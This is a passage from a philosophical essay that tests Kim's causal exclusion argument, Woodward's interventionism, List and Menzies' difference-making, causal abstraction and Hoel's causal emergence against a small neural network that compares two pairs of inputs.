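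B1 therefore causes the answer over a limited range of activations, which includes all those produced by inputs of 0s and 1s and many others. This is compatible with Woodward's account, because his criterion is relative to background circumstances and he lets causal claims differ in stability, meaning how far they continue to hold as circumstances change. In another paper, *Downward Causation and Levels*, he also allows a few exceptions among realisers, requiring only that all or almost all of them have the same effect. In the gas, the exceptional arrangements are so rare that the chance of meeting one is zero, but anyone can produce the network's exceptions by entering a large number. Only a restriction on the inputs excludes them, and a causal claim about B1 ought to state that restriction.

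### B1 and the units after it

Kim argued that a pain cannot cause a later brain state, because an earlier brain state already does. This would be downward causation, in which a higher-level variable causes a lower-level one. By Woodward's criterion, the network contains downward causation. Changing B1 from 1 to 0 raises the activation of one unit in the second hidden layer, the unit that holds a, from 0 to 1. The rise is the same whether (1, 0) or (0, 1) realises the change.

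Woodward defends downward causation with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, in which the voltage across a neuron's membrane affects how easily ions flow through channels in the membrane. Critics might object that the channels are parts of the membrane, and that a whole cannot act on its own parts because causes must be distinct from their effects. Woodward accepts this requirement but replies that causation relates variables rather than things, and a variable of the whole can be distinct from a variable of a part. His test is whether we can set each variable to any of its values, whatever value we give the other. Hodgkin and Huxley could do this for the voltage using a voltage clamp, a device that held it at a chosen level whatever the channels were doing.

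B1 and the unit that holds a pass the same test. We can set B1 to 0 by writing (1, 0) into h1 and h2, and still overwrite the later unit with 0 or 1. B1 and its own units fail the test, because we cannot set B1 to 0 while both units hold 0. So B1 can cause changes in later layers, but it does not cause the activations that realise it. The network is also simpler than the neuron in that its activations affect only later layers, whereas ions flowing through the neuron's channels change the voltage in turn, which creates a loop.

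Like Woodward, the physicist George Ellis holds that one shows top-down causation by manipulating a higher-level variable and finding that lower-level ones reliably change. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), he and the physicist Barbara Drossel make the stronger claim that algorithms determine whether electrons flow through particular transistors, and that this is strong emergence, in which the higher level has effects that the lower level does not account for on its own.

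The first part of that claim fits Woodward's criterion, since a different program would send the currents elsewhere. The running network doesn't support the second part, because every activation after the input is a function of earlier activations. Someone who knows that h1 and h2 hold (1, 0) learns nothing about the later layers from also being told that B1 is 0. The algorithm also doesn't act separately on the weights, since changing it means changing numbers that the hardware stores as physical states.

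### List and Menzies on what makes a difference

List and Menzies require more of a cause than Woodward's permissive criterion does. For them, F causes G only if two conditions hold:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

To evaluate such conditionals, they follow the philosopher David Lewis, who ranked possible situations by their similarity to the actual one. "If F were absent, G would be absent" is true if G is absent in all the most similar situations without F. Unlike Lewis, List and Menzies let other situations count as equally similar to the actual one if they differ from it only in ways that don't matter. Otherwise the first condition could seem trivial when F is in fact present, because the actual situation would be the only one to consider.

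One of their examples is a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured the patient, and taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, because 200 mg would have worked too. So a cause must be neither too vague nor too specific. Woodward treats this as a virtue of causal explanations, but for List and Menzies it decides whether a causal claim is true.

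Their main case comes from research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from average firing rates with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing have the same average. List and Menzies suppose that if the monkey had not been in its exact neural state, it would have been in another state that realised the same intention, and would have reached for the same target. The particular neural state then does not meet the second condition, although it was sufficient for the movement. The intention meets both conditions, so on their account it is the cause.

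Suppose that M makes a difference to an effect E, and let N be the realiser of M on that occasion. They prove that N fails to make a difference to E exactly when E is present in at least one of the most similar situations without N in which M is still present through a different realiser. N always satisfies the first condition, because M and N are both actually present, so the most similar situations with N are among the most similar ones with M, and E is present in all of those. The second condition requires E to be absent from all the most similar situations without N. E is absent from any of these that also lack M, because M makes a difference to it, so the condition can fail only in those where M has a different realiser.

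When that happens, List and Menzies call the relation between M and E realisation-insensitive and say that M excludes N (downwards exclusion). If the relation is realisation-sensitive, M and N are both causes, and the exclusion principle is false of that system. Upwards exclusion, the kind Kim had in mind, occurs when N makes a difference and M does not. This can also happen in a network. If a probe reads only h1, then (1, 0) sets it off and (0, 1) does not, so the pattern can make a difference to the probe when B1 does not. So whether higher-level causes survive depends on the system, and no general principle about causation settles it.

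### Which alternative is nearest

The answer to that question also depends on which situations count as most similar. For example, in the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair is unequal, the second matches, and the answer is "no". If we keep the second pair fixed, whether the pattern (1, 0) makes a difference depends on what the first pair would have been if the units had not held that pattern.

| What counts as the nearest change | Nearest first pairs without the pattern (1, 0) | Answers | Is the pattern a cause? | Is B1 a cause? |
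|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one input | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | yes, yes | yes | yes |
| Swap the two items | (0, 1) | no | no | yes |
| Any other first pair | (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) | yes, yes, no | no | yes |

If the nearest change flips one input, the first pair becomes equal and the answer changes, so B1 and its realiser are both causes. If the nearest change swaps the two items, the pattern (1, 0) disappears but the answer stays the same, so only B1 is a cause. The network's behaviour is the same in every row of the table.

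List and Menzies define a relation as realisation-sensitive if the effect is absent in all the nearest situations where the higher-level property has a different realiser. In the first row, where the nearest change flips one input, there are no such situations, so the definition applies trivially. B1 then counts as realisation-sensitive, which is strange because swapping its realisers never changes the answer. Conditional irrelevance describes this case better because it covers all the realisers in the range, whichever is nearest.

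The same rule can also give different results in different networks. With two possible items, it counts the realiser as a cause. In the network with three shapes, however, replacing one shape in a mismatched pair can leave it mismatched, as when A and B become A and C. The answer then stays "no", so the realiser fails the second condition and B1 excludes it.

List and Menzies leave the choice of ordering to context. They suggest that the special sciences usually require higher-level causal relations to persist when the realiser changes, and that this makes downwards exclusion common. An interpretability researcher could adopt that convention, which would favour the second or third row of the table. But then the conclusion that the units are not a cause would depend partly on the convention, because the weights do not determine which pattern would have occurred instead.

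### Objections to downwards exclusion

In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell (2016) argues that the two conditions make too many ordinary claims false. By the reasoning about the pigeon, Socrates's drinking hemlock did not cause his death, because other poisons would also have killed him; only his drinking poison did. List and Menzies could reply that if Socrates had not drunk hemlock, he would have drunk nothing harmful. But in the pigeon case they assume that if the target had not been scarlet, it would have been another shade of red, although there is no crimson target in the story ready to replace it. McDonnell, following Weslake, finds it implausible that our causal judgements depend on such unstated details.

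Backup causes pose a second difficulty. Suppose Suzy throws the only rock at a window and breaks it, but if she had not thrown it, Billy, who never misses, would have. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the second condition, though everyone agrees that it caused the break. McDonnell notes that List and Menzies seem forced to say that a child's throw broke the window but Suzy's did not.

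We can build the same arrangement from units. Let p hold 1, let q = ReLU(1 − p), and let z = p + q. Since p is 1, q is 0, and the whole of z comes from p. If p had been 0, q would have been 1, and z would have been the same. So p fails the second condition. Woodward's method handles the case by holding the backup fixed. With q held at 0, switching off p brings z down to 0, and p is a cause. (Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter have argued, in different ways, that similar reasoning counts against variables like B1.)

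These objections do not affect Woodward's reply to Kim. He says that a higher-level cause does not exclude a lower-level one, and that a causal claim need not be proportional to be true. McDonnell also concludes that proportionality makes for better explanations but is not a condition on causes, and adds that it therefore cannot answer the exclusion argument. This is a problem for List and Menzies but not for Woodward, who counts B1 as a cause because some intervention on it changes the answer, and uses proportionality only to compare causal claims that are already true. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with Woodward and with List and Menzies that Kim relies on a contentious view of causation, but thinks that List and Menzies put too much weight on realisation-sensitivity.

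Downwards exclusion is compatible with closure if closure requires only a sufficient condition at the level of the units. One might object that if B1 is the only cause, the output seems to lack a cause at that level, which would violate closure. But (1, 0) is still sufficient for y = 0.01, even if it doesn't count as a difference-maker.

Kim could still reply that all of this concerns dependence, whereas he was asking what produces the effect. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant, which is absurd. Their complaint is fair about brains but weaker about a neural network, where we can say that one activation helps to produce another if it is an input to the other's formula and has a nonzero weight. On that definition, the exclusion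 argument has a definite meaning, and B1 produces nothing. But the network would still respond to interventions on B1 exactly as before, so the two sides would agree about the result of every experiment and disagree about which relation should be called "causation".

### Variables defined by what they do

Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, raises a different problem for Woodward, arguing that by Woodward's conditions the properties described by role functionalism cause nothing. Role functionalists, like Kim, define pain by its causal role, but they identify it with being in some state or other that plays the role, not with that state itself.

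If pain is by definition a state that causes avoidance, nobody can set pain to "present" and avoidance to "absent". The two variables then fail the test that the membrane's voltage passed, so pain cannot cause avoidance. Rellihan thinks it does not help to say that pain causes avoidance only with some probability, because the definition then rules out pain without that probability of avoidance.

B1 faces the same problem if we define it by its role, as functional reduction does. The combination of B1 = 0, a matching second pair and the answer "yes" is then impossible. The problem disappears if we define B1 by the activations, as 0 when a is above 0. An experimenter can then write (1, 0) into the first two units, leave the second pair matching, and overwrite the output with 0.

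Rellihan's other main argument is that the realisers of pain are not interchangeable. Humans, octopuses and perhaps cyborgs could all be in pain, but putting a cyborg's state into a human brain would more likely cause a seizure than avoidance. Conditional irrelevance therefore fails. Rellihan thinks that describing the effect more broadly, as whatever avoidance suits the creature, makes higher-level causes too easy to find, since we could then invent a property that hurricanes and fires share, and cite as evidence that they both cause "flood or smoke".

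The same problem arises between networks that solve the same task. A second network could be just like the first, except that its first two hidden units deal with the second pair and its next two with the first pair. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), writing the first network's pattern for "equal", (0, 0), into the first two units changes the first network's answer from "no" to "yes". In the second network, those units already hold (0, 0), so the answer stays "no". The two networks realise "the first pair is equal" in ways that are not interchangeable.

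Rellihan leaves open whether to give up functionalism or interventionism. A functionalist might adopt Kim's view, to which the argument does not apply, and accept that pain in general is not a single cause. The corresponding step for networks is to define B1 separately for each network, by that network's activations, so that the two networks have different B1 variables. Saying that both networks run the same algorithm then requires a rule for each network that matches its activations to the algorithm's variables.

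## Causal abstraction: when an algorithm's interventions match the network's

To say that two networks run the same algorithm, we need a rule for each network that matches its activations to the algorithm's variables, and a way to check the rule. The theory of causal abstraction provides both. Geiger, Harding and Icard use it to answer an older question about what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to carry out a particular computation. Hilary Putnam first answered that we must be able to map the system's states onto the computation's states so that the steps correspond. This condition is too weak because, as Putnam later pointed out, almost any physical system meets it. The philosopher David Chalmers added that the system's parts must stand in the same causal relations as the computation's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard make that requirement precise by saying that a network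 implements an algorithm only if the algorithm, treated as a causal model, is a causal abstraction of the network.

### The equation

In the running example, the low-level network L has thirteen variables, one per unit. The high-level algorithm H has seven: the four inputs A1 to A4, the two comparisons B1 and B2, and the answer C, which is 1 for "same relation" and 0 otherwise.

Two maps connect the models. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if the following equation holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

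τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Run(L, i) is the state the network ends up in after intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the network and then summarise the resulting state in the algorithm's terms. On the right, we put the intervention into the algorithm's terms and run the algorithm with it. Both sides are complete states, so the internal variables must match as well as the outputs. The map ω must also preserve inclusion, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does, its counterpart must do everything the other's counterpart does. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary behaviour as well as experiments.

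### Grouping units

The most direct way to build the two maps is to give each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of units and a rule that turns the group's activations into the variable's value. If the maps satisfy the equation, H is a constructive abstraction of L. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that every constructive abstraction can be broken down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

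In the running example, we drop the network's second hidden layer, so that y depends directly on h1 to h4. We merge h1 and h2 into one variable whose values are patterns such as (1, 0), and do the same with h3 and h4. Finally, we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B1 = 0, (0, 0) becomes B1 = 1, and every y above 0 becomes C = 0.

A proposed algorithm can easily go wrong when it merges values. According to *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), we can lump different versions of a treatment together as "treated" so long as they would all lead to the same outcome. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, likewise warn against replacing several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum have different effects. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be merged because the next layer uses only the sum of the two values.

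This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance. The definition also specifies which effects count, because the equation compares states only after summarising them. In the larger network with three shapes, different mismatches can give slightly different values of y, but every value above 0 becomes C = 0, so the difference doesn't affect the comparison.

### One experiment at both levels

On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs are unequal and the answer is "yes". We replace the activations of h3 and h4 with their values on the input (0, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair is equal.

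| Step | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Find the replacement by running (0, 0, 1, 1) | (h3, h4) = (0, 0) | B2 = 1 |
| Give the input (1, 0, 0, 1) | x1 to x4 = 1, 0, 0, 1 | A1 to A4 = 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Process the first pair | (h1, h2) = (1, 0) | B1 = 0 |
| Overwrite the result for the second pair | (h3, h4) goes from (0, 1) to (0, 0) | B2 goes from 0 to 1 |
| Compute the second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | no counterpart |
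| Compute the answer | y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | B1 and B2 differ, so C = 0 |

We now summarise the network's final state. The inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The pattern (1, 0) gives B1 = 0, the pattern (0, 0) gives B2 = 1, and y = 0.01 gives C = 0. The algorithm's final state matches this in all seven variables. Without the swap, both would have output "yes".

After the swap, B2 is 1 although x3 and x4 still differ. B2 is therefore a state inside the network that can fail to match the fact about the input it normally tracks. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this mismatch as misrepresentation, and many philosophers hold that something can represent a fact only if it can also misrepresent it.

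One agreement is weak evidence, but this network is small enough to check every case. There are 16 possible inputs made of 0s and 1s, and we can leave each of the two pairs of units alone or set it to one of three patterns, which makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 experiments. In all of them a and b are 0 or 1, and y depends only on a and b, so the four-row table of the network's outputs covers all 256. For the larger network, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine an input with one source of replacement activations, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. They provide code that checks the equation.

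The test can also reject a match that looks good. Suppose we match B1 to the unit in the second hidden layer that holds a, since a probe on that unit would predict B1 perfectly. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the layer holds 1, 0, 1, 0, and y is 0.01. We set the third unit, which holds a, to 0, its value when the first pair is equal. The algorithm now outputs "yes", because B1 and B2 are both 1. But in the network y rises to 1, which still means "no", because the first unit in the layer holds a difference that the network computed from the old value of a. The third unit affects the output, but not in the way that B1 does in the algorithm.

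### Where the match has to stop

Geiger, Harding and Icard's rule counts the pattern (1, 1) as "equal", but the network treats it as "different", so the equation fails for that pattern.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid this by building the map from the network's runs. They give the network an input, record the pattern in the matched units, and assign that pattern the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. Patterns that no input produces get no value, so in our network the three patterns that occur keep their values and (1, 1) gets none. If two inputs produced the same pattern but different values of B1, no map could work, and we would have to give up the match. Beckers and Halpern require a map that covers every state, so they would accept this map only if we first restricted the activations to those it covers.

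The map doesn't have to leave out every pattern that no input produces. For example, (0.5, 0.5) works just like (1, 0). We could define B1 as 1 for a sum of 0 and as 0 for any sum from 1 to 199, do the same for B2, and the equation would still hold. But we can't extend the map to every pattern, because neither value of B1 fits (200, 0).

Some interventions also have no counterpart because they set only part of a group. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a high-level model that records only the number of yes votes in each group. Making one voter vote yes does not fix the group's total, so it is unclear which high-level intervention corresponds to it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls such cases partial interventions on a high-level variable. Setting h1 without h2 is a partial intervention, so a claim that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network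 doesn't cover it, or changes to the second hidden layer.

### Describing the same state in new coordinates

Grouping works only if each variable has its own units, but a network can spread two variables over the same units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example with two inputs, s and t, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units that hold the point (s, t) rotated by 20 degrees. The hidden units hold about 1.28 and 0.60 when s and t are both 1, and about 0.34 and 0.94 when only t is 1. Changing either input changes both units, so neither unit matches either input. But if we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, one equals s and the other equals t.

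A translation is a one-to-one re-description of this kind. It loses no information, since we can always convert back, and the re-described network does everything the original did. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow it because a system has no single correct set of variables, and what counts as a variable depends on which operations we treat as basic. Grouping does lose information, but it is allowed because the equation ensures that the lost information makes no difference to the variables we keep. Geiger, Harding and Icard call H an abstraction under translation if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L, and they require this for implementation.

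We can translate the running network by replacing h1 and h2 with their sum a and their difference d = h1 − h2. We can recover both units from a and d, because h1 = (a + d)/2 and h2 = (a − d)/2. The next layer uses only a, so we can match B1 to a and drop d, which indicates only which item was larger.

Setting a while leaving d alone is an unusual operation on the original units. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), a and d are both 1. If we set a to 0, h1 becomes 0.5 and h2 becomes −0.5. No ReLU unit can produce a negative activation, but y still falls to 0 and the answer is "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The operation replaces the functions for h1 and h2 with new ones that depend on the old, since each unit now gets half the difference between the values the two would have had. Operations that turn old functions into new ones are called interventionals. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a set of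 them only if they behave like ordinary interventions. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the second setting in place.

Matching an algorithm to a trained network seems to require re-describing the network's activations. Geiger and his co-authors could not match groups of units to B1 and B2 in a network trained on this task, but they could after rotating the activations. If every one-to-one re-description is allowed, however complicated, far too many algorithms may match the network.

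### Which interventions the claim covers

The equation is demanding only if it covers enough interventions, and the theory grew stricter as people noticed this.

An early version of causal abstraction, in Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt's *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2016), started from data. The method groups images that have the same effects, and groups neural responses that have the same causes. The paper tested it on a simulation of 100 neurons and images that contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse 80 per cent of the time, and a vertical bar makes the same half fire in a rhythm equally often. The images don't affect the other neurons. From 10,000 images, the method recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response, and it disregarded the rhythms of the other neurons.

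Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations for probabilistic causal models in 2017. Their definition let researchers choose the map between interventions separately from the map between states. Beckers and Halpern showed that this allows too much. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, and the two variables are unconnected in another. In the first model we allow only interventions that set X1, and in the second only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If we match "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them. Beckers and Halpern therefore let the map between states determine which interventions match. Setting X1 alone in one model then has to match setting X1 alone in the other, so the two models no longer count as transformations of each other. They also defined constructive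 abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to interventionals, so that it also covers translations such as rotations.

Exact agreement is rare outside hand-built examples, so researchers also measure the degree of agreement. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score depends on which interventions the researcher samples. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives a graded measure of error from the equation to help decide when a high-level model can safely replace a low-level one.

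### What the equation leaves open about exclusion

The claim that the network answered "no" because the first pair was unequal is accurate if activations can be matched to values so that the equation holds over a stated set of interventions. This test also distinguishes B1 from the barometer, because the model containing B1 passes all 256 experiments, while a model in which the barometer causes storms would fail. But passing does not show that B1 has any causal power beyond that of its realiser.

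Someone who accepts Kim's argument can therefore accept the result. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on a higher-level variable as setting the lower-level variables to some state that corresponds to the desired value. On that definition, every experiment on B1 is an experiment on h1 and h2, and the right-hand side of the equation is a separate calculation that happens nowhere in the network. The equation is then a fact about the units, namely that we can sort their patterns into groups whose members have the same effects on the answer. An exclusionist can add that we can work out the algorithm from the network and the map, but the algorithm doesn't determine the network, since the network that handles the second pair in its first two units runs the same algorithm with a different map.

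An interventionist thinks this leaves nothing out. By Woodward's criterion, B1 and its units all cause the answer, and the equation is consistent with that. Its merging of values, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain with Yablo's pigeon, is also a formal counterpart to Woodward's preference for proportional causes.

One can also deny that the levels ever compete. B1 is a variable only in H and h1 only in L, so neither model contains an effect with one cause at each level. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) defends a view of this kind, on which supervenience is only a functional dependency. People sense an exclusion problem when a dependency holds but does not appear as a path in the causal graph. The same puzzle arises if we ask whether a computer's chip or its video player puts a film on the screen. On this view, the only empirical question is whether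 the higher-level dependency holds. If it doesn't, the abstraction is broken.

The exclusionist can reasonably object that putting the causes in separate models removes the competition from the diagrams, but there is still only one output, and we can still ask what produced it. As with Kim's argument, though, the objection applies to activations too. An exact transformation of an exact transformation is itself exact, so we can move from hardware to activations and from activations to the algorithm by the same relation, and nothing in that relation singles out activations as the level where causation happens. Activations can even do worse on the test. Because the hardware rounds 0.99, the network's formula is slightly wrong about the machine, but the algorithm is not wrong in this way, since the rounded output still means "no".

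Geiger, Harding and Icard don't discuss Kim's argument, but their position is closest to the interventionist's. They adopt an interventionist account of explanation, in which explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it and saying what would have happened otherwise. They compare the algorithm to a map for controlling the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also give some support to the idea that the levels don't compete, since they describe models related by an exact transformation as "consistent descriptions of the same causal situation". Neither paper claims that an algorithm gives a network effects that its activations lack. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accept from the start that vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything a network does.

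## Causal emergence: the claim that the higher level can be the stronger cause

List and Menzies argue that a higher-level variable can be a cause when its realiser is not. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel treats causation as a matter of degree and tries to measure it. In 2013 he and two colleagues presented small systems in which a coarser description scored higher on a measure of causal strength than the finest one, and called this causal emergence. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) suggests treating the causal role of higher levels as a choice between causal models of the same system rather than as a philosophical problem. He accepts supervenience, so the finest description settles every coarser one, but he denies that the finest description is always the best account of what causes what.

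### Effective information

Hoel's theory covers systems with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Suppose an experimenter sets such a system to each of its n states equally often and records which state follows. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information, in bits, between the state the experimenter set and the state that followed. It measures how much we learn, on average, about what happened next from knowing what the experimenter did:

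EI = H(E) − H(E|C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state over the whole experiment, and H(E|C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know which state the experimenter set. If a system has four states and each leads to a different one, EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If each state is equally likely to lead to any of the four, EI is 0.

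The experimenter puts the system in each state equally often so that the score depends only on how the system responds, not on which states it usually visits. Hoel compares this to a randomised trial.

Two properties of the system can lower EI. One is noise, which Hoel measures by determinism, and the other is overlap between the effects of different states, which he calls degeneracy:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log2(n)

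degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log2(n)

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if all next states are equally common over the experiment, and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism gives what Hoel calls effectiveness, and EI is the effectiveness multiplied by the size of the system:

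EI = log2(n) × (determinism − degeneracy)

Size matters because a cause with more settings can control more. A light switch that reliably turns a bulb on and off has an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions that reliably sets 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits, although both devices are perfectly effective.

### Why a coarser description can score higher

To compare levels, Hoel groups states together and treats each group as one state of a coarser model. Setting the system to a group means setting it to each member of the group equally often. He then searches all groupings for the one with the highest EI. If that grouping is coarser than the original model, the system shows causal emergence, measured as the grouping's EI minus the original model's EI.

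One of Hoel's examples has eight states. The first seven move at random among themselves, each with probability 1/7, and the eighth always stays where it is. Over the whole experiment, all eight next states are equally common, so H(E) is 3 bits and there is no degeneracy. If the experimenter sets one of the first seven states, log2(7), or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty remains about the next state. The average over all eight states is 2.46 bits, so EI is about 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55). If we merge the seven random states into one, the system has two states, each always followed by itself, and EI is 1 bit. EI rises because the increase in effectiveness, from 0.18 to 1, outweighs the fall in size from 3 to 1.

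The gap widens as the noisy group grows. With a thousand states, 999 of them random, the micro-level score is about 0.01 bits, while the merged description still scores 1 bit.

Hoel uses an analogy with error-correcting codes to explain how a description that leaves things out could contain more causal information. Shannon showed that a noisy communication channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which information can get through reliably, and that a sender can approach this rate by choosing signals that the receiver won't confuse. In a smaller system, each of three states leads at random to one of the three, and a fourth always leads to itself. A sender who uses all four states as signals sends 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 bits get through. A twelve-bit message takes six steps and probably arrives with errors. If the sender uses only two signals, "one of the first three" and "the fourth",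 the message takes twelve steps and arrives intact. According to Hoel, a higher-level description is a code of this kind, and it uses more of the system's causal capacity than the finest description does.

The analogy also shows that the gain comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. In the eight-state system, an experimenter testing the finest description sets the eighth state one time in eight, but one testing the merged description sets it half the time. Hoel acknowledges that a coarser model changes these frequencies and regards this as the way a model reaches the system's capacity, but his critics see it as a reason to doubt that the gain belongs to the system. Hoel also counts a model as higher-level if it leaves states out. When six of eight states jump to any of the eight at random and the other two stay put, EI is 0.63 bits, but a model that contains only the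 two stable states has an EI of 1 bit.

### The network's first layer

A trained network with fixed weights has no noise, so each state has one successor, determinism is already 1, and EI equals H(E). A coarser description can then have higher EI only by reducing degeneracy. Suppose two AND gates read the same two inputs. Three of the four input combinations produce (0, 0) and one produces (1, 1), so EI is 0.81 bits. Merging the three combinations that produce (0, 0) raises EI to 1 bit. Hoel's example, a network of six AND gates, goes from 2.43 to 3 bits, the same values as three such pairs.

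If no two states led to the same next state, there would be no degeneracy to remove and so no causal emergence. Hoel leaves open whether the lowest level of physics is like this. The layers of a neural network usually aren't, because ReLU discards information.

The network that compares two pairs discards some information in its first step, from x1 and x2 to h1 and h2. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, we can write the pair (x1, x2) as one of four states, and the pattern (h1, h2) likewise. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) lead to the same pattern. The table gives the scores of four descriptions, each grouping the inputs and the patterns in the same way.

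| Description of the first pair | States | Degeneracy | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| every input separate | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| "equal", (1, 0), (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1.585 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), "different" | 3 | 0.42 | 0.918 |
| B1: "equal", "different" | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Merging the two equal inputs raises EI from 1.5 to log2(3), about 1.585 bits. No description could score higher, because the layer produces only three different patterns. B1 scores 1 bit, less than the finest description, because it treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same although the layer sends them to different patterns. In the larger network with three shapes, the nine possible first pairs produce seven patterns. The finest description scores 2.64 bits, merging the three equal pairs raises this to 2.81, and B1 still scores 1.

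So a researcher who searched this layer for the grouping with the highest EI would find a three-state variable instead of the algorithm's B1. B1 becomes the better description only at the next step, from h1 and h2 to their sum a, which is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we set h1 and h2 with equal probability to each of the three patterns that occur, EI is 0.92 bits, and merging (1, 0) with (0, 1) raises it to 1 bit. If we score both steps together, from the input pair to a, the four separate inputs and B1 both have an EI of 1 bit.

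This limits how useful EI is for finding algorithms. A step scores higher on EI when it gives different outputs for different inputs, but an algorithm often has to give the same output for different inputs, as B1 does.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel now thinks that EI misses some cases of causal emergence. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) gives an example with eight states in two groups of four, where the system moves at random among the states of its current group. The eight-state and two-group descriptions both have an EI of 1 bit, because the larger number of states in the first exactly offsets its noise. EI therefore shows no emergence, even though the system's next group is fully predictable and its next state is not. The four inputs and B1 tie for a similar reason, with degeneracy in place of noise.

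The new version drops the size of the system from the score and starts from two simpler measures. For a cause c and an effect e:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause in the set)

Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is high if the effect rarely happens without that cause. Hoel's example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature is necessary for that reading, but the exact positions of the room's particles are not, since countless other arrangements would give the same reading. In the network's first layer, the input (1, 1) produces the pattern (0, 0). One of the other three inputs also produces it, so the necessity of (1, 1) is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. The necessity of (1, 0) for its own pattern, which no other input produces, is 1.

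Determinism generalises sufficiency to a whole system, and specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, generalises necessity. Hoel calls these measures causal primitives, or CP, and combines them into one score:

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

This equals effectiveness in the older theory. We can also replace determinism and specificity with average sufficiency and necessity, and the two versions usually rise and fall together. For the eight states in two groups, CP rises from 1/3 to 1 when we merge each group into a single state.

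Hoel also now credits several levels instead of looking for one winner. He starts from the finest description and merges states step by step along a path, crediting each scale with whatever it adds to the CP of the scale before it. The path ends at the scale with the highest CP or, if several tie, at the one that merges least. Every scale on the path must also be consistent with the finest description, meaning it gives the same probabilities for where the system will be over the next few steps. In one of his eight-state examples, four states have identical transition probabilities. Merging them raises CP from 0.66 to 1, and further merging adds nothing.

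In the network's first layer, CP is 0.75 for the four separate inputs and 1 for both the three-state description and B1. The three-state description therefore adds 0.25 and B1 adds nothing further, so under Hoel's rule for ties the path stops before B1.

The result changes if the effect is a instead of the pattern in h1 and h2. Measured by average sufficiency and necessity, the four separate inputs score 0.67. Merging the two equal inputs leaves the score at 0.67, and merging the two unequal ones as well raises it to 1. The whole gain now comes at B1. Both results are correct, so we have to specify the effect when we claim that B1 is causally emergent, just as we had to for the claim that nothing beneath B1 matters.

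### What the theory implies about exclusion

In Hoel's original theory, the level with the highest EI was the causally relevant one and could exclude the micro level, which reversed Kim's argument. Hoel now considers that result counterintuitive. In the new version the levels don't compete, and higher levels add to the micro level's own contribution. He holds that a higher level can be fully reducible to the micro level while its gain in CP is not, because the gain comes from lower uncertainty about causes and effects, which multiple realisation makes possible.

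In the network, the pattern (1, 0) is sufficient for a = 1, since a is always 1 when it occurs. Its necessity is only 1/2, because one of the other two patterns, (0, 1), also gives a = 1. For the higher-level cause B1 = 0, sufficiency and necessity are both 1. The micro level of a deterministic network always has a sufficiency of 1, so the higher level can gain only in necessity. But Kim's exclusion argument uses only sufficiency, so a defender of Kim could accept all of Hoel's numbers and still say that the pattern produced the effect, however many other patterns would have done the same.

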